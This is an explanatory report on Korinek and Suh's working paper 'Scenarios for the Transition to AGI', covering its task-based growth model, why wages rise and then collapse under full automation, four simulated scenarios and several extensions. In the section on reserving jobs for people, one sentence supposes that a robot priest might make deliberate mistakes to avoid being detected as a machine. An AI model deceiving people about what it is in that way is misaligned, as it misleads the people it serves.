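# Korinek and Suh's "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI": a model of growth and wages under automation

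## The paper, its authors and the economics behind it

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is a working paper in which the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ask what happens to wages if machines become able to do all the work that people do. In their model, output keeps growing, and in their simulations it grows much faster than it does today, while wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work, which is low but above zero. Wages can rise for ever if there are always some hard tasks that only people can do and the stock of machines grows fast enough, but they can also fall years before the last task is automated.

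The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can perform. Other definitions are weaker. OpenAI's, which Korinek quoted in an interview with Sablik (2025), *Anton Korinek*, for the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, only requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Both definitions include physical work as well as desk work, so even a very clever chatbot would meet neither. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Korinek puts the purely cognitive part of the economy at only 10 to 20 percent, depending on the measure. The paper's end point therefore requires many capable robots.

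### Publication and authors

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American organisation through which many economists first circulate their research, issued the paper in March 2024 as working paper 32255. Korinek and Suh also posted it on the preprint server arXiv, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) in London published it as a discussion paper. The paper lists affiliations with the University of Virginia, the Brookings Institution (a think tank in Washington) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Some version existed a few months earlier, since Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, already cites "Korinek and Suh 2023".

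No journal has published the paper so far. In November 2026, Suh's author page (*Donghyun Suh*) on RePEc, a large bibliographic index of economics, listed the three working-paper versions and no article. None carried the "revised" note that RePEc attaches to updated preprints. Korinek's faculty page at UVA Darden (*Anton Korinek*) also still lists it as a working paper, dated March 2024.

The abstracts differ in one place, the condition under which wages keep rising. In the arXiv wording, which GovAI's listing of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* reproduces, task complexity must have a "sufficiently thick infinite tail", meaning that there is an endless supply of harder and harder tasks and that this supply thins out slowly. In the NBER abstract, automation must proceed "sufficiently slowly".

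A thick tail of complex tasks and slow technical progress have similar effects in the model. The share of tasks left to people shrinks each year at a rate equal to how quickly the supply of harder tasks thins out multiplied by how quickly machines improve. A thick tail makes the first factor small, slow progress makes the second small, and in the long run only their product matters. The arXiv wording is still safer because it includes the word "infinite". If human tasks have a maximum complexity, even slow automation eventually reaches all of them.

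Korinek studied in Vienna, earned a doctorate at Columbia in 2007 and became known for his research on financial crises. He turned to AI in 2015, the year his first child was born, and joined the University of Virginia in 2018. RePEc lists Suh in the same economics department and dates Suh's final degree to 2024. The only journal article it lists for Suh, from 2019, is about how South Korean households invest under uncertainty.

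After writing the paper, Korinek founded a research group at Virginia, the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI), which Sablik dates to August 2025. "Transformative" AI, a looser idea than AGI, means AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it can do everything a person can. EconTAI also runs scenario-planning workshops across the university, where staff and students from other fields work out what rapid progress in AI would do to their own subject. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that Korinek is now EconTAI's faculty co-director and describes its target as "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI".

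Korinek is on leave from his Virginia professorship. By July 2026 he was head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Buie-Moltz 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). Anthropic describes the job as leading an effort to study how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. He had earlier sat on the company's economic advisory council. His job is relevant to his later papers for readers who worry about an AI company paying for research on AI's effects, but the 2024 paper came out before he took it. He also holds posts at the NBER, CEPR, Brookings and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

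### Capital, pay and substitution

The argument of the paper rests on four ideas from ordinary economics, and a bakery is enough to explain all of them.

*Capital* means the things people have made in order to make other things. In the bakery it is the ovens, the mixers and the delivery van. In the wider economy it also includes factories, power plants, server farms and robots. An economy can always add capital by saving, which means consuming only part of what it produces and putting the rest into new machines. Saving does not add land, and so far it has not added workers either, because their number depends on how many people there are.

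The second idea is *marginal product*, the extra output that one more worker brings when everything else stays the same. Suppose the bakery has two ovens and four bakers, and a fifth baker would let it sell 60 more loaves a day, each worth $2 after the cost of flour and power. The fifth baker's marginal product is $120 a day, so the bakery gains by hiring for less than that and loses by paying more. If the going wage is $100, other bakeries in the same position also want another baker, and their bidding pushes the wage up towards $120. This is why economists expect pay in a competitive market to settle at the marginal product of labour. The same reasoning applies to machines, so the return on an oven is what the last oven adds.

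The $120 depends on the number of ovens and colleagues as well as on the baker. With a third oven, the same baker might add 90 loaves, but with ten colleagues already sharing two ovens, the baker would add almost nothing. Labour earns a lot when it is scarce compared with the capital it works with. Korinek's lecture uses this idea to explain the history of living standards. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input, an extra farmhand produced about as much as he ate, and the gains went to landlords. Then machines multiplied faster than people, labour became the scarce input, and living standards in the advanced countries rose roughly twentyfold.

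If a machine that does everything the fifth baker does rents for $40 a day, no bakery will pay a baker more than $40 for that work, since competition drives the wage towards the cost of the machine. This has happened to single trades before, usually without disaster for workers as a whole, because the baker can move to work that machines cannot do. Korinek and Suh ask what happens when too little such work is left, or none. In their model, everyone who wants a job finds one at the market wage, so any damage shows up in pay rather than unemployment. Korinek defends this focus on pay by arguing that the number of people who want to work hardly changes, so weaker demand for labour mostly means lower wages once an economy has adjusted.

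The third idea, the *labour share*, is the part of income that goes to workers. If the bakery earns $1,000 a day after ingredients and its bakers take home $600, its labour share is 60 percent. For the whole American economy, Korinek gave Sablik a figure of roughly two-thirds, while Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from 60 percent. A falling labour share is not by itself evidence that workers are getting poorer, because wages can rise as the share falls. If better ovens triple the bakery's income to $3,000 and the same bakers get 30 percent of it, they take home $900, which is 50 percent more than before even though their share has halved.

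The last term is the *elasticity of substitution*, usually written σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. It is high for butter and margarine but very low for kneading and baking, because no amount of extra dough replaces an oven. If σ is 0.5 and kneading becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to baking, the bakery will use only about 5 percent more kneading for each unit of baking, so it spends a smaller share of its budget on kneading even though it does more of it. Whenever σ is below 1, spending shifts in this way from tasks that have become cheap to those that are still expensive. This shift benefits people if machines do the cheap tasks and people do the expensive ones, and it is the main reason automation can raise wages.

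In the paper, σ describes how well one task can substitute for another, and Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5 in their main simulations. It does not describe substitution between machines and people within a task, which they assume is perfect. Once machines can do a task, a unit of capital and a unit of labour do it equally well.

### Task models before 2024

For most of the twentieth century, the standard growth model treated capital and labour as two aggregate inputs that firms combined to produce output, and better technology made the combination more productive. This left no natural place for automation, in which a machine takes over a particular task that a person used to do. The task-based approach fixes this by having capital and labour perform tasks, which together produce output. Korinek and Suh draw on two well-known papers that take this approach.

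Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) describes an economy that assembles its final product from many intermediate steps. Inventors have found ways to do some of these steps by machine, which takes less labour but more capital. The others can only be done by hand. A firm adopts the machine only where wages are high enough to make it worthwhile. As a result, rich countries automate and poorer ones often do not, so new inventions can widen the gap between them.

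Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), keep the idea of a range of tasks but let the range move at both ends. Automation shifts existing tasks to machines, while people invent new, more complex tasks at which human workers have an advantage. In their model, automation affects workers in two ways. The *displacement effect* pushes people out of automated tasks and crowds them into the remaining ones. The *productivity effect* makes the whole economy more efficient, which raises demand for the tasks people still do.

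The bakery example illustrates the two effects. Each cake needs one day of mixing and one day of decorating, and more of one can't make up for less of the other (an extreme case, with σ equal to zero). Ten bakers without machines make five cakes a day. One more baker would add half a cake, so the wage is half a cake. Then mixing machines arrive, each of which does as much mixing in a day as one baker.

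- With twenty machines, all ten bakers can decorate. The bakery makes ten cakes, one more baker would add a whole cake, and the wage doubles. Another machine would add nothing, because mixing is already plentiful.
- With only four machines, seven bakers decorate and three still mix alongside the machines. The bakery makes seven cakes. One more baker adds half a cake, and so does one more machine. The wage is exactly where it started, and the whole gain of two cakes goes to the owner of the machines.

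The invention is the same in both cases. What differs is how much capital there is to make use of it, and this is why the paper speaks of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. (If the twenty machines learned to decorate as well, output would rise again, to fifteen cakes, and the wage would go back to half a cake.)

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, one long-run outcome is an economy in which machines do everything, which happens when capital is cheap enough relative to labour. But they focus on the balanced case, where automation makes labour cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent new tasks, so workers keep a role in production. That fits the past two centuries fairly well. In the lecture, Korinek replies that no economic law makes technology create good jobs for people, and that the pattern belonged to a period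 when human labour was the bottleneck. He also told Sablik that economists have spent so long refuting the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a limited amount of work to go round, that they find it hard to change course when technological unemployment becomes a serious possibility for other reasons.

Korinek and Suh therefore focus on the limiting case in which all or nearly all tasks are automated. They divide human work into what they call atomistic tasks, units so small that they stay the same as jobs appear and disappear. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them, and they assume that automation progresses from simpler to more complex tasks.

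In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new occupation can be something machines can't do at first. But if work consists of unchanging small units, a new occupation is only a new bundle of old units, and machines that can already do every unit can do the occupation from its first day. New kinds of jobs then don't protect workers by themselves. What happens to workers depends on whether the ranking of units has a top, and on how much capital the economy has built by the time machines get near it.

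## Why wages first rise and then collapse in the model

Korinek and Suh treat all the work people do as computation, so they rank tasks by how much computation they require. They derive their wage results from how the scarcity of workers relative to machines changes as automation moves up that ranking.

### Tasks and the production function

Atomistic tasks are much smaller than the tasks in job descriptions. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists teaching economic theory as a single task of economists. Korinek and Suh break it into smaller tasks, including planning the course, recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech, grading problem sets and reading students' faces. Even a new job such as prompt engineering breaks down into steps that people could do long before chatbots, such as writing a first attempt and judging the result.

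A task that is easy for a person can be complex for a machine. Adding two numbers takes a simple computer one operation, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a great deal of computation. The *automation index*, written I, is the highest complexity that machines can handle at a given time. Korinek and Suh assume that it grows exponentially, as computing power has done. The wage results require only a fixed ranking of tasks and a frontier that moves up the ranking, so they would still hold if complexity were measured by something other than computation.

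The letter Φ stands for the share of all tasks below that frontier. On those tasks, output is simply the capital plus the labour that firms put into them. On the others, only labour produces anything. If firms spread their capital K evenly over the automated tasks, each gets k = K/Φ, and if they spread their labour L over the remaining tasks, each gets ℓ = L/(1−Φ). Total output is then

Y = A × [Φ × k^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ) × ℓ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

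where A is productivity and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With the authors' value of σ = 0.5, this becomes much simpler:

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]

Both terms in the bracket act as bottlenecks. If either capital or labour is scarce relative to the tasks it has to do, its term is large and output is low, however plentiful the other input is.

The simulations in "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" start from A = 0.5, K = 4.6, L = 1 and Φ = 0.608. L = 1 is the whole workforce, so K = 4.6 means the existing machines could do 4.6 times as much work as all the workers, but only on tasks machines can do. The paper uses these starting values of K and Φ to give a labour share of 66 percent.

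The evidence for the value of σ is thinner than its frequent use suggests. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 again in their 2026 model and trace it, through Acemoglu and Restrepo, to Anders Humlum's estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Those groups are much broader than tasks such as reading a face, and other estimates range from below one to above one. Korinek and Suh's main results assume a value below one.

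### When labour stops being scarce

Suppose that each automated task has more capital on it than each human-only task has labour, so that k is larger than ℓ. Then firms use workers only where machines can't do the job, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. In terms of totals, the condition is

K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

This is the labour-scarce region, which Korinek and Suh think describes the past two centuries. Automation erodes the condition for labour scarcity by spreading the same capital over more tasks and concentrating the same workers in fewer.

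At some point k and ℓ are equal. If automation goes further, there are more workers than the human-only tasks can usefully absorb, and firms put some of them back on tasks that machines also do. An extra worker now adds exactly what an extra unit of capital adds. Output becomes

Y = A × (K + L)

and both the wage and the return on capital equal A. This is the labour-abundant region. The bakery with only four mixing machines was already in it, since three of its bakers were still mixing alongside them.

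With K = 4.6 and L = 1, the crossing comes when machines can do 4.6/5.6 of all tasks, or about 82 percent. So wages reach their lowest point while machines still cannot do the other 18 percent.

Surprisingly, the condition does not include the elasticity σ. Workers can lose their high pay even if nothing can replace the tasks that only they can do, because the whole workforce is available for the few tasks that are left. Competition among workers then lowers the pay for those tasks to what the same people would earn doing tasks that machines can also do. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, a training centre for officials, Korinek writes that "labor loses the race" under AGI, even though output grows faster.

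### The rise and fall of wages with fixed capital

Before the crossing, automation pushes wages in two directions. With σ = 0.5 the wage is

w = (1/A) × [Y × (1−Φ)/L]²

so it rises whenever output grows by a larger percentage than the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The growth in output is the productivity effect, and the shrinking share is the displacement effect.

The table shows how the wage changes as automation advances while the capital stock stays at 4.6. The figures are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas and starting values.

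| Share of tasks automated (Φ) | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.58 (peak wage) | 1.99 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 0.608 (paper's starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 0.80 | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 0.82 and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

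Early in the transition, workers receive nearly all income. Capital is so plentiful on the few tasks it can do that an extra machine adds almost nothing to output, while each newly automated task frees workers for the tasks that limit output. At 30 percent automation, automating one more percentage point of tasks raises the wage by about 5 percent through productivity and lowers it by about 3 percent through displacement.

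Further automation then lowers wages more than it raises them. At the paper's starting point, automating one more percentage point of work adds 4.4 percent to wages and takes away 5.1 percent. At 80 percent automation, the same step adds only 0.6 percent, because capital is no longer much more plentiful than labour. It takes away 10 percent, because one percentage point is now a twentieth of the work left for people.

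From the starting point to the crossing, output rises by 31 percent and the wage falls by 64 percent. Capital income roughly triples, from 0.73 to 2.30. After the crossing, further automation changes nothing, because machines and workers are already interchangeable at the margin and there is no extra capital to use on the newly automated tasks.

The last wage in the table equals the first. In the model, a worker in a fully automated economy earns what a worker would earn in an economy with no useful machines, although output is more than five times as high. (Economists disagree about whether that is the right baseline for calling the fall a collapse.)

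The paper's starting point is also slightly past the peak. With these values, wages would already be falling if saving only replaced worn-out machines, so all the wage growth in the simulations depends on people building more capital.

The fall can be much steeper than in the table. Korinek and Suh also consider a case with ten times as much capital as labour and σ at 0.2, which makes tasks harder to substitute for one another. Wages there rise with no sign of the coming fall until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and then drop by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent.

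### What more capital can and can't do

More capital raises the peak wage and shifts both the peak and the collapse to higher levels of automation. If the capital stock in the example doubles to 9.2, the peak wage rises from 1.42 to 2.20, and the crossing moves from 82 to 90 percent of tasks. At 80 percent automation, the wage is 1.67 instead of 0.62. Workers gain because the extra machines make the remaining human tasks the bottleneck again, which is how investment normally benefits them.

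But as more tasks are automated, it takes more investment to keep wages from falling. Korinek and Suh derive a "balancing" saving rate, which would exactly offset the effect of automation on wages. With their starting values, holding the wage steady in a year when one more percentage point of tasks becomes automatable requires net saving of about 2 percent of output. With the same capital stock but 80 percent of tasks already automated, it requires about 10 percent.

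In the model, a representative household owns all the capital and divides its income between consumption and saving according to the return on capital. The household discounts the future by 4 percent a year and capital wears out at 10 percent a year, so the household stops adding to the capital stock once the gross return falls to 14 percent.

Proposition 5 uses this to bound the path of wages without specifying how the household trades off consumption now against consumption later. The lower bound is the path with capital frozen, as in the table. The upper bound is the path on which the capital stock jumps to the level where the return is 14 percent immediately after every advance in automation. The actual wage must lie between them, provided the economy didn't start with too much capital.

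Below full automation, the upper limit on the wage is very high. At 90 percent automation it is about 13.7, almost ten times the starting wage, though the economy would need about nineteen times its starting capital for the wage to get there. At 99 percent it is above 1,100. At 100 percent it drops to 0.50, the same as the lower limit.

Wages drop because output in the labour-abundant region is Y = A(K+L), so another unit of labour adds A to output however much capital there is. Capital raises wages only by making some human task a bottleneck, and no such tasks remain when machines can do every task. Saving still makes the household richer without limit, but only as an owner of capital, so no saving behaviour can prevent the wage collapse once all tasks are automated. This eventually happens if human tasks have a maximum complexity.

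In practice the fall comes earlier, because labour stays scarce only if the capital stock grows without bound as the last tasks are automated. Capital has to be more than 99 times labour when 99 percent of tasks are automated, and more than 999 times when 99.9 percent are. No economy with a finite capital stock can sustain this up to the last task, so wages reach A before full automation, and saving only affects how long before.

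The model has perfect competition and an efficient outcome, so neither the rise nor the collapse in wages comes from a market failure. Korinek is hopeful about this in an article for the IMF's magazine. He argues that wages collapse because abundant machines replace scarce labour, and that this also makes output take off, so the gains could compensate workers if institutions exist to share them. The model does not show how the gains are divided, because its representative household receives the return on capital as well as the wage, while a worker who owns no capital gets only the wage.

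### The race when hard tasks never run out

The outcome is different if task complexity has no upper limit. Korinek and Suh model this case with a Pareto distribution, in which tasks become rarer as complexity rises but never disappear. The share of tasks left to people then shrinks at a constant annual rate, λg, where λ measures how quickly tasks become rarer with complexity and g is the growth rate of the automation index. That share halves in 69 years if the rate is 1 percent, and in less than four years if it is 18 percent.

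Whether workers stay scarce depends on a comparison of two growth rates. The amount of capital per worker that keeps labour scarce is Φ/(1−Φ), and once most tasks are automated this grows at about λg. Capital itself can't grow for ever at any speed. When machines do nearly everything, its return approaches A, and the household's saving makes the economy grow at

(A − ρ − δ)/η

where ρ is the discount rate, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how reluctant the household is to put off consumption. With the paper's values (ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2), that is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18 percent a year. This is one of the two thresholds in Proposition 7. The other is 1−σ times as large, which is 9 percent.

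- If λg is above 18 percent, automation outruns capital. The economy ends up in the labour-abundant region, wages fall to A and they stay there, even though harder tasks never run out.
- If λg is between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow for ever at a rate of (18% − λg)/σ. Capital is what holds them back, so faster automation is bad for wages. At 12 percent automation they grow by 12 percent a year, and at 15 percent by only 6 percent.
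- If λg is 9 percent or less, wages grow for ever at λg/(1−σ), which is twice λg. Capital is plentiful and workers are the bottleneck, so faster automation is good for wages. At 1 percent they grow by 2 percent a year, and at 9 percent by 18 percent.

"Sufficiently slowly" in the NBER abstract therefore means a rate below 18 percent a year with Korinek and Suh's values. That's very fast, but there are two reasons not to conclude from it that wages are safe at any realistic speed.

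The 18 percent growth rate of capital applies only in the long run. At the starting point, the return on capital is only about 16 percent, just above the 14 percent at which the household stops adding to its capital, so the capital stock at first grows far more slowly. A burst of automation can therefore push wages down for years before capital catches up, as it does in one of the paper's simulations.

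The thresholds also depend heavily on A. With A at 0.5, a machine in a fully automated economy earns half its own value every year before wear, and in the long run the household saves 56 percent of output. With A at 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the thresholds fall from 9 and 18 percent to 4 and 8 percent. Korinek and Suh call 0.5 standard, but it comes from models of economies in which people still do much of the work, and nobody has observed the return on capital in an economy where they do none. The existence of the two thresholds is a more solid result than their values. Obstacles that the basic model leaves out, such as a limited supply of land or minerals, can remove the favourable cases.

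The March 2024 text also contains an error about the labour share. Proposition 7 states that between the two thresholds this share tends to one, so that workers eventually receive all income. The growth rates in the same proposition imply that it tends to zero. At 12 percent automation, wages grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18 percent, so workers' share of output keeps shrinking. In the appendix proof, capital's share tends to one, which is consistent with the growth rates. The wrong value in the proposition probably comes from a case in that proof where labour's share would tend to one, which is ruled out as contradictory.

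The paper's formula for slower automation also suggests that the proposition is wrong. Under the formula, the long-run labour share is 57 percent when λg is 1 percent and falls to zero as λg reaches 9 percent. If the proposition were right, the share would then jump from zero to 100 percent as automation became slightly faster. The copy on GovAI's website has the same wording, and RePEc lists no version from after 2024 that could have corrected it.

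The error does not affect the wage results, but it changes what the middle case looks like. In that case, wages rise without limit while labour's share of total income falls towards zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) notes that progressive automation can produce the same combination in an earlier model by Ray and Mookherjee (2022).

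## The four scenarios and the changes that alter their outcome

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios to show what happens on the way to the long run. All four start with the same capital, workforce and share of automated tasks. They differ in how quickly the remaining tasks are automated and in whether all of them eventually are.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year and never run out | Rise by about 2 percent a year |
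| Baseline AGI | Fall to zero in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Fall to zero in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink very fast at first, but an endless tail remains | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

Under business as usual, output also grows by about 2 percent a year, much as it has in rich countries over the past century. This match is weak evidence for the model, because long-run growth in this scenario is twice the chosen rate of task automation.

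In the two AGI scenarios, the share of tasks left to people falls by a constant amount each year, about 2 percentage points in the baseline and about 8 in the aggressive version. Wages in the aggressive scenario collapse when machines still can't do about 16 percent of tasks. Saving makes little difference at that speed, since even if the capital stock didn't grow, the economy would take 2.7 years to reach the labour-abundant region. The baseline leaves more time to build machines, and labour's share of income starts to fall fast only around year 14.

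Wages settle at 0.50 in both cases, down from 1.40 at the start. Output growth levels off at 18 percent a year, so output doubles roughly every four years. Workers receive about a sixth of all income when the aggressive scenario enters the labour-abundant region, and less than 3 percent ten years later.

In the fourth scenario, machines take over most tasks within a few years, but some stay human, for example because law or custom reserves them for people. Wages collapse about as early as in the aggressive scenario. Capital then grows quickly while the share of tasks left to humans shrinks slowly, so labour eventually becomes scarce again. If 5 percent of tasks stay human, this happens once there is more than 19 times as much capital as labour. An economy that starts with about five times as much capital as labour needs roughly six years to get there at the model's growth rates, which is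 close to the timing in the simulation. During those years, a worker with no savings lives on little more than a third of the old wage.

### Where the dates come from

Korinek and Suh took the figures of 20 and 5 years from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for foundational work on neural networks. In May 2023, Hinton said AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), and added that he had little confidence in the range.

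The simulations also apply Hinton's range more broadly than he did. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) describes Hinton's forecast as one about intellectual tasks, but wages in the model depend on all work, including physical work. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) wrote that robots able to do any human task would probably take longer than five years, although AGI might help to design them. The aggressive scenario is therefore faster than Korinek expected for the economy as a whole.

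In his 2023 IMF article, Korinek presents the first three scenarios to policymakers and gives each a probability above 10 percent. He says he is highly uncertain, and the three minimums leave up to 70 percent unassigned, so they don't show which scenario is most likely. They are a reason to prepare for all three. He also asks readers to treat the simulated paths as possibilities rather than predictions, because regulation, slow-moving organisations and chip shortages could all delay the change.

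In his October 2024 slides for the JVI, Korinek kept the 10 percent threshold but changed the fast scenario's timeline to 3 to 5 years. In September 2025, he told Sablik his best guess was that the leading AI companies were "not too wrong" about their own timelines.

### When land or minerals limit growth

In the basic model, every input other than labour is capital that people can accumulate. In an extension, Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, M, whose supply nobody can increase. It stands for land, minerals or, in the very long run, matter and energy. Chips and chip factories don't count, however scarce they are at the moment, because people can build more of them. Output becomes

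Y = A × X^α × M^(1−α)

where X is what all the tasks produce together and 1−α is the share of income that goes to the owners of the fixed factor.

Each extra machine now shares the same land and minerals, so the return on capital falls as capital grows. Once the return reaches 14 percent, the household stops adding machines. Automation continues and, no matter how slow, must eventually overtake the capital stock, even if hard tasks never run out. Growth then ends and wages fall toward 0.14, a tenth of their starting level and far below the 0.50 of the basic model.

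Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which a fixed factor receives 10 percent of income and task automation proceeds at a constant rate. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour loses its scarcity after 25.

These dates are much less certain than the direction of the result. If automation started from the same point and proceeded at the business-as-usual scenario's 1 percent rate, machines would do only 69 percent of tasks after 25 years. Labour could have stopped being scarce by then only if the capital stock had fallen by half. The simulation must therefore use faster automation or other starting values, which the paper does not state. With the usual values and one unit of the fixed factor, capital could grow to more than 100,000 times labour before its return fell to 14 percent, and wages would rise for centuries in the meantime.

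A 10 percent share is also on the high side. In their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise. They note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth, and that rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations. They conclude that resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future, but expect them to slow it somewhat.

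### When machines also do the research

In all four simulations, productivity A stays constant. Wages equal A after a collapse, so anything that raises A then raises them too.

Korinek and Suh treat research as another set of tasks, some of which machines can do. The pace of discovery depends on the machines and people doing research and on how much earlier discoveries help or hinder new ones. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output pays for more machines, and some of those machines do research, which improves technology again. Growth keeps accelerating once

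Γ > (1−Φ) × (1−θ)

where Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is their share of ordinary production tasks, and θ measures the effect of past discoveries on new ones. A negative θ means that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

If θ is −1 and machines can do 30 percent of research, growth explodes once they can do more than 85 percent of production. With the same θ, if machines can do only 70 percent of production, growth explodes once they can do more than 60 percent of research. As long as machines can do some research, enough automation in production can always make up for the research they can't do, because it lets the stock of machines grow so fast.

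Above this threshold, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can do that, so in practice this means growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. Wages also rise without limit because they never fall below A, even though labour's share of income shrinks. Korinek and Suh prove this for a simpler case in which σ is 1, the saving rate is constant and machines never wear out. Their simulation replaces these simplifications with ordinary production and saving, and output also explodes shortly after year 10.

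A later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026), generalises the condition from one research sector to many. It models a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, help software researchers, whose improved software then helps chip designers. Growth becomes explosive if this technological feedback, together with the financial feedback from higher output funding more research, outweighs the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

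In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that a singularity occurs within six years if machines do all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Bottleneck tasks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough. In 2026 Korinek gave Cole a shorter figure, "as little as three years", for the case where AI research is fully automated. These results are about growth, and whether wages also rise depends on what else limits the economy.

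### Fixed factors against automated research

In the last two extensions, fixed factors lower the return on capital and bring on the wage collapse, while automated research raises both the return and the wage. Korinek and Suh expect rapid technological progress that eventually runs into fixed factors, but they do not combine the two extensions in one model. The paper therefore does not show where wages end up when both forces operate.

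Trammell and Korinek's survey fills part of the gap by combining a fixed factor, such as land, with steady productivity growth. Output then grows forever. Its long-run growth rate is about 1.5 times the rate of productivity growth without full automation, and 20 times that rate if automation is full and land's share of output is 5 percent.

Fast growth alone doesn't bring rising wages, though. Once workers and machines are interchangeable, the wage equals the return on capital, and the household's saving ties that return to the growth rate. With Korinek and Suh's values, the wage in a steadily growing economy is

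w = 0.14 + 2g

where g is the yearly growth rate. This gives 0.14 for an economy that has stopped growing and 0.50 for one that grows by 18 percent a year. If productivity rises by 1 percent a year and the fixed factor has a 10 percent share, a fully automated economy grows by 10 percent a year, but the wage stays at 0.34. It rises only if growth itself speeds up, so what matters for workers is how long automated research can keep accelerating before scarce land, minerals or energy slow it down.

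### Reserving work for people

Society could also choose to leave some tasks to people after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In the model, this choice has the same effect on wages as a technical limit on automation. If people permanently kept 10 percent of tasks and nothing else changed, wages could rise to the upper limit for 90 percent automation, about 13.7, and then level off. Permanently reserving tasks for people can also protect wages when a factor of production is fixed, provided the economy can build enough capital before the return on capital falls too far. Just slowing automation would not protect them, because automation still catches up in the end.

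It is doubtful that such a reserve would last. If machines became much fairer judges than people, leaving trials to human judges would be hard to justify. A robot priest might become impossible to tell from a human one, and might even make deliberate mistakes to avoid detection. Korinek's 2024 essay on economic policy lists eight reasons people might keep some work. He classes four as temporary: the time it takes to produce and adopt machines, know-how that nobody has written down, distrust of machines, and current law. The other four, such as the wish to watch human athletes or to have a human therapist, have deeper roots in human nature and values, but he expects even these to weaken.

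A government could instead slow automation without stopping it. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the constant rate of automation that makes wages grow fastest in the long run is 9 percent a year, the lower of the two thresholds in Proposition 7.

In the baseline AGI scenario, this limit has no effect until year 14, when machines can do about 88 percent of tasks. From then on the government holds automation back, and wages, instead of collapsing, keep growing at a rate that approaches 18 percent a year. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all of its potential output. Its growth rate approaches that of the fully automated economy so gradually that the gap in output keeps widening.

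This makes slower automation a very expensive way to support workers in the long run. In his essay, Korinek prefers to let output grow and give a small part of it to people whose labour has lost value, though he warns the politics could be difficult. Reserving jobs also keeps Φ low, so machines have to do a larger share of research before growth can take off.

### Unequal workers and scarce chips

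In the basic model all workers are alike, so their wages rise and fall together. Another extension gives each worker a skill level, the most complex task that worker can do. When automation passes this level, the worker's pay drops to A, and any training that made the worker more productive no longer raises it. Workers whose skill levels are still above the level of automation share the remaining tasks among fewer people.

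Suppose machines can do 70 percent of tasks and have overtaken half the workforce, while capital is still at its starting level. The overtaken half earns 0.50 and the other half earns 2.36. If everyone had equal skills, everyone would earn 1.17. As automation continues, the well-paid group shrinks towards nothing. Its pay can rise without limit if some people can do tasks of any complexity. If human skill has a maximum, even the last members of the group eventually lose their advantage.

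The better-paid group need not be the most educated, because the model ranks tasks by how hard they are for machines. Korinek's essay also cites early studies in which generative AI helped less skilled and less experienced workers more than experts, which reduced the value of expertise somewhat. These findings do not fit well with the simple view that automation affects the least educated workers first and the most educated last.

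The last extension covers the chips that AI runs on. The basic model lets firms move capital freely to newly automated tasks, but much real capital can't be reused this way. An oven, for example, can't do bookkeeping. This hardly matters if automation advances slowly and steadily, because people can build the right machines as they need them. But after a sudden breakthrough, there may be almost no chips available for a large set of tasks that machines could do.

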